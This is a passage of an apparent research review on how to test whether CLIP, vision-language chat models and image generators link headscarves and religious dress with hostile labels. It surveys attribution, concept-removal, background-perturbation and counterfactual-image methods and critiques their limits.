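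A researcher could use FACET to test whether CLIP recognises nurses less often when they wear headscarves. The measure would be the share of nurses with headscarves whom CLIP labels correctly, minus the share for nurses without them. Because "nurse", unlike "terrorist", can be a correct label, this test would also detect a kind of harm that the audits of CLIP missed, which is failing to give people a label that fits them.

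However, FACET has an average of only about 38 people with headscarves for each of its 52 occupations and activities. Gustafson and colleagues compare two groups only if both have at least 50 examples, and they run this test only on images with a single person. Matching the nurses by age, skin tone and setting would shrink the groups further.

### Hiding the scarf from the model

Comparing a picture with a partly hidden version of itself keeps the person the same. But painting over a scarf leaves a black shape around the face, which a model can also respond to. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi's *Concept Regions Matter* avoids this problem with a method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which blocks the model's access to part of the picture.

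The CLIP model they mainly used cuts a picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, each with its own embedding. CCI sorts the patches into clusters with similar embeddings, seven in the paper's illustration. In a portrait, the scarf might form one cluster and the face another. CCI then blocks one cluster at every layer, so that no other part of the model can draw information from those patches, and recomputes the cosine similarity between the image and the label. If s is the original similarity and sₖ the similarity with cluster k blocked, the importance of that cluster is

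wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

The software colours each cluster by its importance to make a heat map.

Researchers check such maps by replacing a picture's pixels with noise, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracking how quickly the model's accuracy falls. The better the map, the faster the fall and the smaller the area under the accuracy curve. On ImageNet, that area was 0.181 for CCI, 0.246 for the next-best method and 0.342 for Grad-CAM, which produced the heat map of two women in the hijab audit. CCI also did best of the methods compared when the team started from a blank picture and revealed the highest-ranked pixels first.

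CCI would therefore be better than Grad-CAM for repeating that audit. But CCI's importance scores always add up to 1, so its maps, like Grad-CAM's, can show a bright area where the model barely responds. Researchers would have to report the raw drops, s − sₖ, and compare them with the drops for a control word such as "teacher".

A small drop would not prove that the scarf is harmless, either. Agarwal and colleagues used their heat maps to sort CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet and attributed only 9.1% of them to the background. Yet when they used an image generator to move objects from 33 ImageNet classes to new backgrounds, accuracy fell by an average of 24 percentage points, and by more than 50 for some classes. The generator may have damaged some of the objects. A background may also mislead a model without contributing most to the final label. A scarf might do the same, and the visible oval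 of a face could still suggest a scarf after the scarf's patches are blocked.

CCI was tested on animals and objects, and nobody knows how often it would put a headscarf in its own cluster. A cluster that mixed the scarf with hair or shoulders would make it harder to tell whether the scarf itself carries the association.

### Removing a concept from the embedding

A third approach expresses a picture's embedding as a sum of named concepts, then removes one. Bhalla and colleagues introduced one such method, SpLiCE, for CLIP.

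They took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from LAION-400M captions, leaving out near-duplicates, and computed an embedding for each with CLIP's text encoder. Because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, they subtracted the average from each kind. For a picture with the embedding z, SpLiCE then looks for the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero.

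C holds the embeddings of all the concepts. The first term measures how far the weighted sum of concepts is from the picture. The second adds up the weights, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. This penalty forces nearly all the weights to zero, and a typical picture has between 5 and 20 concepts left. The researcher can remove a concept by setting its weight to zero and rebuilding the embedding from the others.

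Bhalla and colleagues tried this on glasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. After they removed "glasses" and "eyewear", CLIP's accuracy at telling who was wearing glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy on gender fell from 97% to 96%. A test of the hijab would need a similar result, which shows that one can remove information about an accessory without losing much else about the person.

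Suppose that SpLiCE splits a news photograph of a woman into "hijab", "desert" and "crowd", plus other concepts that have no similarity to the label "terrorist". Each concept contributes its weight times its similarity to the label, and the contributions add up to a score of 0.120. The score is invented, and the example leaves out the rescaling that SpLiCE applies at the end.

| Concept | Weight in the photo | Similarity to "terrorist" | Contribution | Score after removal |
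|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hijab" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| "desert" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| "crowd" | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.110 |

Removing "hijab" halves the score, but removing "desert" lowers it almost as much. An audit that compared this photograph only with a studio portrait of a bareheaded woman would have attributed the whole difference in score to the scarf.

The halved score still doesn't show that the scarf raises the score for "terrorist" more than the scores for other labels. If "hijab" has a similarity of 0.18 to "teacher", removing it lowers the score for "teacher" by 0.054. The scarf then gives "terrorist" an advantage of only 0.006 over "teacher", and "desert" may have much more effect on which label scores highest.

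The answer also depends on the list of concepts. Suppose someone adds "muslim" to the list and its embedding is close to that of "hijab". The method may now split the old weight of 0.30 between them, with 0.10 for "hijab" and 0.20 for "muslim". If both have a similarity of 0.20 to "terrorist", the total score stays at 0.120, but removing "hijab" lowers it only to 0.100. The apparent effect of the scarf is now a third of what it was, even though the photograph and the model haven't changed.

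This is a serious difficulty for religious dress, because the concept "hijab" is the embedding of a word. The MMBias test found that CLIP's text encoder associates Muslims with negative words even when there is no picture, and the embedding of "hijab" could easily carry some of the same association. Removing the concept would remove both the cloth and whatever the word has picked up from captions. SpLiCE can help separate the scarf from the desert behind it, but it can't be used to determine whether the scarf raises the score directly or by marking the woman as Muslim.

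SpLiCE's sum of concepts also only approximates an image's embedding. To check whether embeddings add up in this way, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The mixture of the two pictures' embeddings that best matched the combined image's embedding was close to even, but its cosine similarity to that embedding was only about 0.76. The embeddings that SpLiCE rebuilds from concepts classify images nearly as well as the originals, but they often match the originals no better than embeddings built from random vectors. Anyone who uses SpLiCE on a hijab photograph should first check that the rebuilt embedding gives about the same score for "terrorist" as the original.

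### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to turn an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and to rebuild the embedding from that list. Researchers work out what each position in the list stands for only after training. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applied this method to CLIP and named each position after the word with the closest CLIP text embedding.

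The number of active positions is a compromise, since a short list is easier to read and a long one is more accurate. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one network to work with many different numbers of active positions. The network rebuilds each embedding from its single strongest position, then from the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and training reduces the sum of the errors. The rebuilt embeddings had a cosine similarity of over 0.99 to the originals with about 80% of the positions at zero, which largely solves SpLiCE's accuracy problem.

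To look for bias, one study trained a simple classifier to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA portraits, then increased one concept at a time and converted the result back into an embedding. Increasing "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards male, and increasing "blonde" moved it towards female. The same procedure could show how a hijab concept affects the score for "terrorist", either by adding the concept to a bareheaded woman's portrait or by removing it from a portrait with a scarf.

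But someone would first have to find such a concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues could confirm names for only 140 of the 6,144 positions in one of their networks, or about 2%, including "smile", "ireland" and "germany". If the hijab has no position of its own, its effect may be spread over positions for fabric, faces and the Middle East.

A direction in a model's activations may represent more than the concept it is named after. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which deals with automated language tests, explains that a direction separating examples with a concept from examples without it can also capture other factors that tend to occur with that concept. A "hijab" direction could therefore include brown eyes or a covered neck.

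### Starting from the model's mistakes

The methods described so far require a researcher to suspect beforehand that the scarf is a source of bias. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for misleading features without naming them first. The method needs a set of images with correct class labels, but no labels for the features that might cause bias.

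The method was tested on Waterbirds, a set of images showing land birds and water birds against land or water. In the training images the background matches the bird 95% of the time, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. The method cuts images into patches and finds about ten patterns that recur in the classifier's internal activity. For each misclassified image, it calculates the small change in that activity that would move the classifier towards the right answer. This change tends to add the pattern for sea when the classifier missed a water bird because it was standing on land, and to remove that pattern when the classifier mistook a land bird for a water bird. A pattern's bias score is the average of two rates, how often these changes add the pattern to missed cases and how often they remove it from false alarms.

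Vitry and colleagues then suppressed every pattern with a score above 0.55. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading feature was gender, the equivalent figure rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Suppressing the same number of random patterns had little effect on either figure.

The same treatment failed on coloured digits. Accuracy for the worst group fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which images the team used to find the patterns. They say colour and shape were so entangled that removing one damaged the other. A headscarf could cause similar trouble because it frames the face in nearly every picture that contains one.

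The method can't be applied directly to "terrorist", because a photograph doesn't show whether somebody is one. It would suit an occupation classifier. If the classifier often missed nurses in headscarves, the calculated changes might keep adding a pattern for visible hair, which would show that it was using hair as evidence that someone is a nurse. Vitry and colleagues haven't tested this, and their experiments used conventional image classifiers and a simple digit network, not CLIP.

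### Changing the surroundings

If the surroundings produce an association, changing them should change the score. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to four collections of real photographs used to measure gender bias, including FACET.

The first test was whether the surroundings in photographs of men differ from those in photographs of women. Each photograph was reduced to one kind of information, and a classifier was trained to guess the person's gender from it. For objects, this was a list of the things in the picture, and for the background, it was the photograph with the person blacked out. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

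They then altered each kind of information slightly in the original photographs and measured bias again. For chat models, they measured the difference between how often the model answered "yes" for men and for women to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" For CLIP and similar models, they measured how far the 1,000 best matches for a phrase departed from an even split between men and women. The last two columns give the largest relative change in these scores for any model and collection.

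| What they changed | Gender guessed correctly from it alone | Smallest alteration | Largest change, chat models | Largest change, CLIP-type models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71–81% | Black out 10% of them | 49% | 22% |
| Background | 58–66% | Light blur | 175% | 43% |
| Colour | 56–68% | Small shift in hue | 23% | 1% |
| Lighting | 50–60% | Small shift in brightness | 6% | 3% |

In a check with 200 altered images, people still identified the gender correctly at least 99.5% of the time, so the changes in the results did not come from hiding the person. The alterations also changed which models looked fair. On FACET, Qwen2-VL had the smallest bias of the five chat models, but the second largest after the team blacked out some objects.

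The 175% figure comes from a model whose rate of "yes" answers differed by 0.92 percentage points between men and women before the blur and by 2.53 points afterwards. The change is less than two points, but the percentage is large because the original gap was tiny. The gap kept its direction as it grew, so in this case the backgrounds had been masking part of the model's bias, whereas the usual worry is that a background creates bias where there is none.

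Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes. They suggest combining the two as bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the average relative change and α sets how much stability should count. They describe a model with a bias of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% as more reliably fair than one with a bias of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. Their formula gives that ranking only if α is greater than 2. Reporting the two figures separately seems better, because the combined score depends on a value of α that somebody has to choose.

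The first half of their procedure would be easy to apply to religious dress, and it should come before any claim about the hijab. A researcher could black out the people in a set of photographs and train a classifier to guess which of them wore a headscarf. If it does much better than chance, the two groups were photographed in different kinds of places, and a difference in their "terrorist" scores may have little to do with clothing. The nine-region audit of CLIP would probably fail this check, because its pictures came from separate searches in different countries.

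Blurring the backgrounds would show how much of the association depends on them. If the gap between women with and without a scarf disappears, the setting was probably responsible. If it remains, something about the women themselves must be producing it, which could be their faces, their expressions or the scarf. Blurring can also hide part of the process the test is meant to find. A mosque behind a woman helps to identify her as Muslim, and the model may combine the mosque with the scarf before it produces a hostile label.

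None of these alterations changes the garment. Changing a scarf convincingly requires an image generator, and Hirota and colleagues deliberately avoided image generators, which have their own biases and may alter several features of a picture at once.

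## Experiments that change the clothing and keep the person

A counterfactual image is an edited or generated copy of a picture, meant to differ from the original in only one attribute. If an editor adds only a headscarf to a woman's portrait and a model then judges her differently, the headscarf must have caused the difference. The largest experiment of this kind produced headscarf images, but apparently none were shown to a model. Other experiments have changed ethnicity and dress together, the face alone, or the building around the person.

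### Fifty versions of each of 500 faces

*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 500 realistic portraits of people who don't exist. Each portrait shows a bareheaded person from the shoulders up, with a neutral expression and a white background. The people vary in age, gender, ethnicity and build, and 95 of them have Middle Eastern features. An image editor then made about 50 copies of each portrait, each with one change, such as glasses, a beard or a different style of clothing. The team inspected 90% of the pictures, accepted 98% of those, and regenerated the ones that failed.

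They showed the pictures to six open chat models and asked 25 questions about each picture. Every question offered a favourable and an unfavourable word, such as "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy", "wealthy" or "poor", and "independent" or "dependent". A model may prefer whichever option comes first, so the team asked each question in four arrangements. They ran each arrangement three times.

For a picture x and a pair of words i, φᵢ(x) is the share of valid answers that choose the favourable word. The effect of an edit is

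Δᵢ = φᵢ(edited picture) − φᵢ(original picture)

If 9 of a model's 12 answers about the original image describe a woman as trustworthy, and 6 of 12 do after the editor adds a cap, the shift is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. Kolli and colleagues average these shifts over faces, word pairs and models.

Clothing affected the models' judgments more than any other factor. Worn-out clothes had the largest effect, and formal clothes raised the scores considerably. The effects were strongest for "stylish" and "wealthy" and close to zero for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy".

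The clothing pictures also differ from the originals in showing the whole body, because an outfit doesn't fit into a portrait. Every clothing shift therefore includes the effect of the wider framing. The last two columns below remove most of this effect by comparing each style with casual clothes, which also appear in full-body pictures.

| Clothing | Shift from portrait, young | Shift from portrait, elderly | Compared with casual, young | Compared with casual, elderly |
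|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | +0.021 | +0.097 | 0 | 0 |
| Smart casual | +0.082 | +0.173 | +0.061 | +0.076 |
| Business | +0.085 | +0.163 | +0.064 | +0.066 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | +0.017 | −0.088 | −0.080 |
| Worn-out | −0.174 | −0.148 | −0.195 | −0.245 |

Kolli and colleagues conclude that age amplifies the effect of clothing, since smart casual clothes help elderly people about twice as much as young ones. Most of that difference disappears when smart casual clothes are compared with casual ones. Elderly people seem to gain from any full-body picture, perhaps because their wrinkles look smaller in one. A test of the abaya or the burqa would have the same problem, because those garments also need a full-body view, whereas a headscarf fits in the original portrait.

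### The headscarf that the models didn't judge

*StylisticBias* reports no significant effect for accessories, a category that contains caps, beanies, hats and headscarves, but it almost certainly did not test headscarves. To save computing time, the team showed the models only 34 of the 55 kinds of edit. The full results table has 34 rows, and the only accessories in it are the beanie and the cap, which shifted the scores on Middle Eastern faces by −0.002 and −0.001.

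The missing test would take little work because the team released all the pictures, including those they left out of the experiment. With one headscarf picture per face, it would require about 150,000 questions per model, or 3% of the 4.7 million already run on each model.

Someone would first have to check what the image editor drew, because its instructions for these pictures were only a general template and the words "accessories" and "headscarf". It could have drawn a hijab, a kerchief knotted under the chin or a wrap tied at the back of the head, and only some of these look religious. The list of accessories also applies to male faces, so the pictures may include men in headscarves, and their results would need separate treatment.

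The beanie would make a useful comparison because it also covers hair. If a hijab lowered a score by 0.08 and a beanie lowered it by 0.07, the model would mostly be responding to covered hair. If the beanie had no effect, the drop would have to come from something more specific to the hijab.

### How an average can hide a stereotype

Even if the models had judged the headscarves, an average shift near zero would not rule out a strong effect on one pair of words, because the average covers 25 pairs. Suppose a hijab made every model much less likely to call a woman open-minded, with a shift of −0.25, and changed nothing else. The average shift would be −0.25/25, or −0.01, the same as the cap produced on young faces.

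Effects can also cancel each other out. *StylisticBias* counts both "obedient" (as opposed to "unruly") and "independent" as favourable. A model that associates women in headscarves with submissiveness would call them obedient more often and independent less often. If the shifts were +0.20 and −0.20, they would average to zero, even though both reflect the same stereotype.

Effects on different groups of people can cancel out in the same way. Several facial piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011, and Kolli and colleagues warn that averaging over groups can hide such reversals. A headscarf might likewise have opposite effects on the scores of an elderly European woman and a young Middle Eastern one.

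The questions are another limitation, because none of the 25 pairs contains "terrorist", "dangerous" or "oppressed". A full beard made the models more favourable to Middle Eastern men, raising their scores by 0.065, slightly less than the 0.079 for European men. Yet the audits of CLIP found a strong link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces, and beards may well contribute to it. A model can apparently associate beards with competence or status and also with violence, and questions about competence or status won't reveal the association with violence.

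### When a change of ethnicity brings a veil with it

Open questions let a model use words that the researchers didn't supply. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used such questions with about 171,000 generated pictures of people at work. The pictures come in sets that show the same scene, such as a chef in a kitchen, with people of different perceived race, gender or build, but none of the edits targets clothing.

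The team asked five open chat models to describe each picture, invent a backstory for the person, speak as that person, and list keywords for the person's characteristics and personality. They then looked for words that were typical of one group. A word made the list if it was at least twice as common in texts about that group as in texts about the others, and if it occurred at least ten times. GPT-4 then picked out the words that might refer to stereotypes. These are some of the words it picked for Middle Eastern women:

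| Model | Garments | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7b | none | "terrorist", "conservative", "flirtatious", "maid" |
| LLaVA-13b | "hijab", "niqab", "burka", "abaya" | "devout", "prejudice", "traditionalism" |
| BakLLaVA | "hijab", "niqab", "burka" | "pious", "seductive", "exotic" |
| InstructBLIP | "hijab", "burka" | "oppressive", "pious", "conservative" |
| LLaVA-Gemma | "hijab", "niqab", "burka", "abaya" | "modest", "seductive", "housemaid" |

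"Hijab" and "burka" are on four of the five lists, but hostile words appear much less consistently. "Oppressive" appears only for InstructBLIP, and "terrorist" only for LLaVA-7b, whose list has no garments. "Terrorism" also appears for Middle Eastern men in LLaVA-7b and LLaVA-13b. These results fit the audits of CLIP, in which the hijab was a poor explanation for the link with terrorism.

The lists don't show how often a model used a word or what the word referred to. Each model generated roughly 119,000 texts about Middle Eastern women in this part of the study, so a word could qualify by appearing in fewer than one text in 10,000. "Oppressive" could describe a garment, or a government in an invented backstory.

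A word's absence from a list is also weak evidence. The team compared GPT-4's choices with human judgments of 300 words. People agreed with 82% of the words GPT-4 marked as stereotypical, but GPT-4 found only 29% of the words people considered stereotypical or offensive. "Oppressive" could therefore have been typical of another model's texts and still be missing from the published list.

The bigger problem for a study of religious dress is that the image generator can change the clothing along with the face. It drew each person from a written description, and if it has learned that Middle Eastern women usually wear veils, replacing "White" with "Middle Eastern" in that description will add a veil to some of the pictures. The questions to the chat models never mentioned clothing or religion, so the garment words in their answers suggest that many of the pictures do show veils, although a model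 may also have mentioned some that weren't there.

Howard and colleagues say that their pictures isolate the effect of perceived social attributes because other details stay the same. That condition fails if a veil comes with the ethnicity. Suppose a model uses "oppressive" once in 10,000 texts about White women and six times in 10,000 texts about Middle Eastern women, 40% of whom are veiled. The rate could be 6 for both veiled and unveiled women, in which case the veil makes no difference. It could also be 12 for veiled women and 2 for unveiled women. Both cases give an average of 6, so the study's comparison between ethnic groups can't distinguish them.

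The part of the collection that combines race and gender has 7,936 pictures of Middle Eastern women, and the team released the texts that the models wrote about them. Researchers could label which women are veiled and compare the texts for the two groups. This would no longer be a true counterfactual test, since the image generator may draw veils more often for cleaners than for software developers, but they could compare women in the same occupation.

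GPT-4o answered the same questions about a smaller sample, with about a tenth as many texts per group, so rare words had less chance to appear. Its list for Middle Eastern women is "harem", "desert", "mystical", "modesty" and "conservative", with no garments.

The number ratings did not match the word lists. When the team asked for a first impression of a job candidate from 1 to 10, LLaVA-7b gave Middle Eastern women an average of 7.96 and White women 8.00. BakLLaVA rated Middle Eastern women higher, at 7.55 against 7.09 for White women. A company that tested hiring software only with such ratings could miss that the same model sometimes describes a Middle Eastern woman as a terrorist.

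Some of the hostile words may depend little on the picture. The team also gave the language models inside these systems a written description, such as a Middle Eastern woman's occupation, in place of the image. They measured toxicity as the gap between the most and least toxic answers within each set. The gaps with and without pictures were correlated, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.77. An experiment on the hijab should therefore include a version that replaces the picture with the words "a woman in a hijab". If the answers are just as hostile, the hostility could come from what the language model learned from text.

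### Keeping the clothes and changing the face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues avoided adding a veil by editing only the face. They started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and made ten versions of each, covering five ethnic groups and two genders. The background, pose and clothing stayed the same. The editor could make small changes to hair or accessories if the result would otherwise look wrong, but was told to avoid stereotypes.

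The team tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models. In one task, they showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated, or which the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Of all the questions in these experiments, the one about approaching someone is the closest to a question about danger.

A model with no preference would choose each group in half of its comparisons with any other group. On the question about approaching someone, win rates differed from 50% by an average of 18 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model, partly because the models preferred to approach women. For income, the average difference was 38 to 43 points. Faces alone can therefore change these models' judgments a great deal, so comparing a veiled Middle Eastern woman with an unveiled European one would mix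 the effect of the face with that of the veil.

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's results on their edited photographs with its results on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which clothing and background vary. Gemini chose a salary bracket for each person, and the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the answers for each group departed from the answers for everyone. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. For Middle Eastern people it was 25.8 on the ordinary photographs, the highest of the five ethnic groups, and 2.1 on the edited ones, the lowest.

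Clothing and background could account for much of that drop, but the two collections contain different photographs, so other differences may also have contributed. For education, the figure for Middle Eastern people rose instead, from 0.1 on the ordinary photographs to 0.4 on the edited ones.

The two designs would be most informative together. *StylisticBias* keeps the face and changes what the person wears, while Chen and colleagues do the reverse. Changing the clothes, the face, both or neither in one photograph gives four pictures, which could help show whether a model uses the scarf as a sign of a group or associates it directly with hostile words. The invented figures below show how often a model might call the woman dangerous in each case.

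| Picture | Scarf as a sign of the group | Direct association with the scarf |
|---|---|---|
| European face, no scarf | 5% | 5% |
| European face, scarf | 25% | 20% |
| Middle Eastern face, no scarf | 20% | 20% |
| Middle Eastern face, scarf | 28% | 35% |

If the model treats the scarf as a sign of the group, the scarf would add 20 points to the European face's score but only 8 to the Middle Eastern face's, because that face already suggests the group. If the model instead links the scarf directly to what is being scored, the scarf would add 15 points to both. Real results would probably be less clear-cut, because a model can make both associations and a score that is already high has less room to rise.

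### Moving the same person to a mosque

A hostile association may also come from the setting in which headscarves appear. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) tested the effect of setting with Cultural Counterfactuals, a collection of images that shows the same person in different religious, national and economic surroundings. The religious settings include a church, a mosque, a synagogue, a Hindu temple and a Shinto shrine. They asked models about the person's moral, ethical and political values and collected 4.8 million answers.

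They sorted the values into six types from moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that includes care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. Some models' answers changed with the building. Qwen2.5-VL named more values related to care when the person was in a church, more related to loyalty and purity in a Hindu temple or Shinto shrine, and relatively more related to fairness in a mosque or synagogue. Values related to liberty came up more often with the mosque, the church and the synagogue. A model that connected everything Muslim with oppression would be unlikely to link mosques with liberty, although the questions were about what the person believes, not how others treat them.

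In two other models, Molmo-7B and LLaVA-v1.6, the types of value hardly changed from one religious building to another. These two models also correctly recognised only 52–58% of religious settings, against 75–86% for the other four main models. A model that can't recognise a mosque or a hijab can't react to it as one, so researchers should ask each model to name the garment before they interpret a finding of no bias.

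LLaVA-v1.6 at first seemed the most sensitive to the setting, because its lists of values differed most between pictures of the same person. The team measured sensitivity as one minus the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. For example, two five-word lists that share two words contain eight distinct words, so their overlap is 2/8 and the sensitivity is 0.75.

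But models that choose words partly at random also give different answers for the same picture. The team found that this random variation accounted for at least 98% of the apparent sensitivity of LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo-7B, while almost all of Qwen2.5-VL's sensitivity came from the setting. An experiment that compares descriptions of a woman with and without a scarf also needs to measure how much descriptions of the same picture vary, or it may mistake random variation for an effect of the scarf.

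The study also compared the models' answers with large surveys of what people in different groups say they value. Two of the three main mismatches involve people depicted as Middle Eastern. The effect of a setting can therefore depend on who is shown in it, and the effect of a scarf probably depends on who wears it.

These results concern buildings and would apply to clothing only if the clothing changed too. An image generator that moves a woman into a mosque might also cover her hair, so anyone using such pictures to study religious dress would have to label what the person is wearing in each setting.

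### A real headscarf in a job interview

Filming one person in different clothes avoids the need for an image generator. In 2021, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk did this to test Retorio, software that estimated job applicants' personality traits from short videos. An actress spoke the same text in different outfits, and her personality scores changed when she put on a headscarf. They also changed when she wore glasses, and the reporters found that a picture or bookshelf in the background could affect the scores.

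This is the most direct test of a headscarf in this section, but Retorio's software was not a general vision-language model, and a test with one actress can't show how it treats women in headscarves as a group. The results for glasses and bookshelves suggest that the scores were sensitive to many irrelevant details, so a change after adding a scarf need not reflect bias specific to Muslim women. Changing a score because of a headscarf would still be a serious fault in hiring software, because an applicant who wears one for religious reasons can't be expected to take it off for a better score.

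Repeating such a test with many women would show whether the scores move in a consistent direction. Each woman should record several videos in each outfit, since even a good actress won't speak or smile exactly the same way twice.

### Whether an editor can change a social category

Some scholars object to counterfactual tests of discrimination in general. Issa Kohler-Hausmann made this objection in 2018, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart discussed related problems in machine learning in 2021. Howard and colleagues summarised the objection in their 2024 study as the claim that race and gender can't be separated from the rest of a person's life. Someone who had grown up as a member of another race would have had different experiences and opportunities, so it makes little sense to ask what would have happened to "the same person" if only their race had been different.

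Howard and colleagues accept that this is true of people but argue that it hardly affects their experiment, because they change pictures. A generated chef has no childhood or career that an edit could contradict. They test only whether a model's answer changes when visible signs of race or gender change, which doesn't require deciding what race is.

The reply works as long as the conclusion is about the model's response to a picture. But the objection applies again when someone must decide which visible signs belong to a race. An image generator asked for a Middle Eastern woman may draw her in a veil. Calling the resulting difference "the effect of race" treats the veil as part of being Middle Eastern, which many Middle Eastern women would dispute. Researchers can avoid this by naming what they changed, for example "a darker face and a black headscarf".

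Headscarves are easier to study this way than race, since the same woman can be photographed with and without one. But a headscarf's meaning is harder to isolate. If a woman always wears a hijab outside her home, a photograph without it shows her as few people see her. A headscarf also means something different on a nun, a farmer and a cancer patient, so headscarves may not have a single effect to measure.

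Removing a scarf from a picture also requires the editor to invent hair. In *StylisticBias*, messy hair lowered women's scores by 0.069, while slicked-back hair raised them by 0.004. A hijab with no effect of its own would therefore seem to raise scores when compared with messy hair and to have almost no effect when compared with slicked-back hair. An experiment should compare several ways of tying the scarf with several ordinary hairstyles and report the results for each combination.

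## How image generators and editors add and remove religious dress

Some commercial portrait tools replace a woman's headscarf with invented hair, even though she didn't ask for that. Image generators also dress people in traditional or religious clothes that the description didn't mention. Researchers have measured how often generators add such clothing by coding hundreds or thousands of pictures, but the evidence on removal comes mostly from journalists and one legal scholar, who tried a small number of requests or photographs.

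### Why one generator can do both

Both mistakes could arise because a generator draws what is typical of a description. Many generators also exaggerate what is typical, through a technique called classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021. Such a generator starts with random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step it predicts the noise twice, once with the user's description and once without it, and combines the two predictions:

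guided = without + w × (with − without)

If w is 1, the generator simply follows the description. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, usually runs at about 7.5, which pushes the picture further towards whatever sets the described pictures apart from pictures in general. For a picture x and a description c, the effect on the mix of pictures is roughly

share of x ∝ p(x) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

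The ratio in brackets has the same form as the one that CLIP's training rewards, so guidance favours distinctive features over merely common ones.

Suppose that 2% of all the people in a training set wear a headscarf. Among pictures captioned "a woman from" some country, 40% show one, and among pictures captioned "professional headshot", 0.5% do. Even a mild setting of w = 2 changes these shares a great deal:

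| Description | Headscarf in training pictures | Headscarf in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "a woman from" the country | 40% | 96% |
| "professional headshot" | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The figures are invented, and real generators follow the formula only loosely. But they show how a generator could put headscarves in nearly every image of women from a country, even if most women in the training pictures of that country are bareheaded, while almost never putting one in an office portrait. Both results can occur without hostile captions.

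Hostile words can similarly affect the kind of person a generator draws. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) gave prompts on 160 topics to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a newer model, Flux-1. Over 90% of the pictures for "terrorist" prompts showed people who looked Middle Eastern. Girrbach and colleagues found a much milder, threefold excess for crime words in LAION-400M. This suggests that the generators exaggerate the association, though "terrorist" alone may be more skewed than crime words in general. Most of the people drawn were men, so the result provides little evidence about the hijab.

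### Veils in every picture of Muslim women

People from South Asia noticed the added clothing soon after image generators became popular. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The researchers turned the participants' suggestions into 120 prompts for four generators, and each participant then discussed the pictures for four or five prompts.

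Pakistani participants complained that the generators always showed Muslim women in veils or headscarves, though they had no objection to a headscarf in a picture of a religious festival such as Eid. One participant observed that in pictures of "Political protest in Pakistan", every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt with loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes.

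Generators also put religious dress in the wrong country. Generated images of the Bangladesh Liberation War showed men in turbans, whom a Bangladeshi participant took for Indian soldiers. The neutral prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. A generator can therefore leave Islam out until a prompt mentions it and then draw little besides its visible signs.

Each participant saw only four pictures per prompt, and Qadri and colleagues point out that their study is not a systematic evaluation of the models. It doesn't measure how often generators add a headscarf. It is useful because it shows what people from the region object to, which a count of garments would not show.

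### Traditional clothes for football and coffee

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked two generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for pictures of people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities, such as "a group of people from [country] jogging". This produced 2,060 pictures, one for each combination of country, activity and generator. Alsudais labelled by hand whether each picture showed traditional clothing and, for the two activities that were sports, whether the clothing was impractical.

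People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of the pictures. The rate was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Traditional clothing appeared in 19 of Gemini's 21 pictures of couples from the Middle East and North Africa cooking at home.

These figures give the share of pictures in which at least one person wears clothing that looks traditional for the region, whether or not it is religious. A high rate isn't necessarily wrong, because many men in the Gulf do wear a long robe to a café. The study doesn't compare the pictures with what people in those countries wear when they cook or drink coffee, so we can't tell whether 70.4% is an exaggeration.

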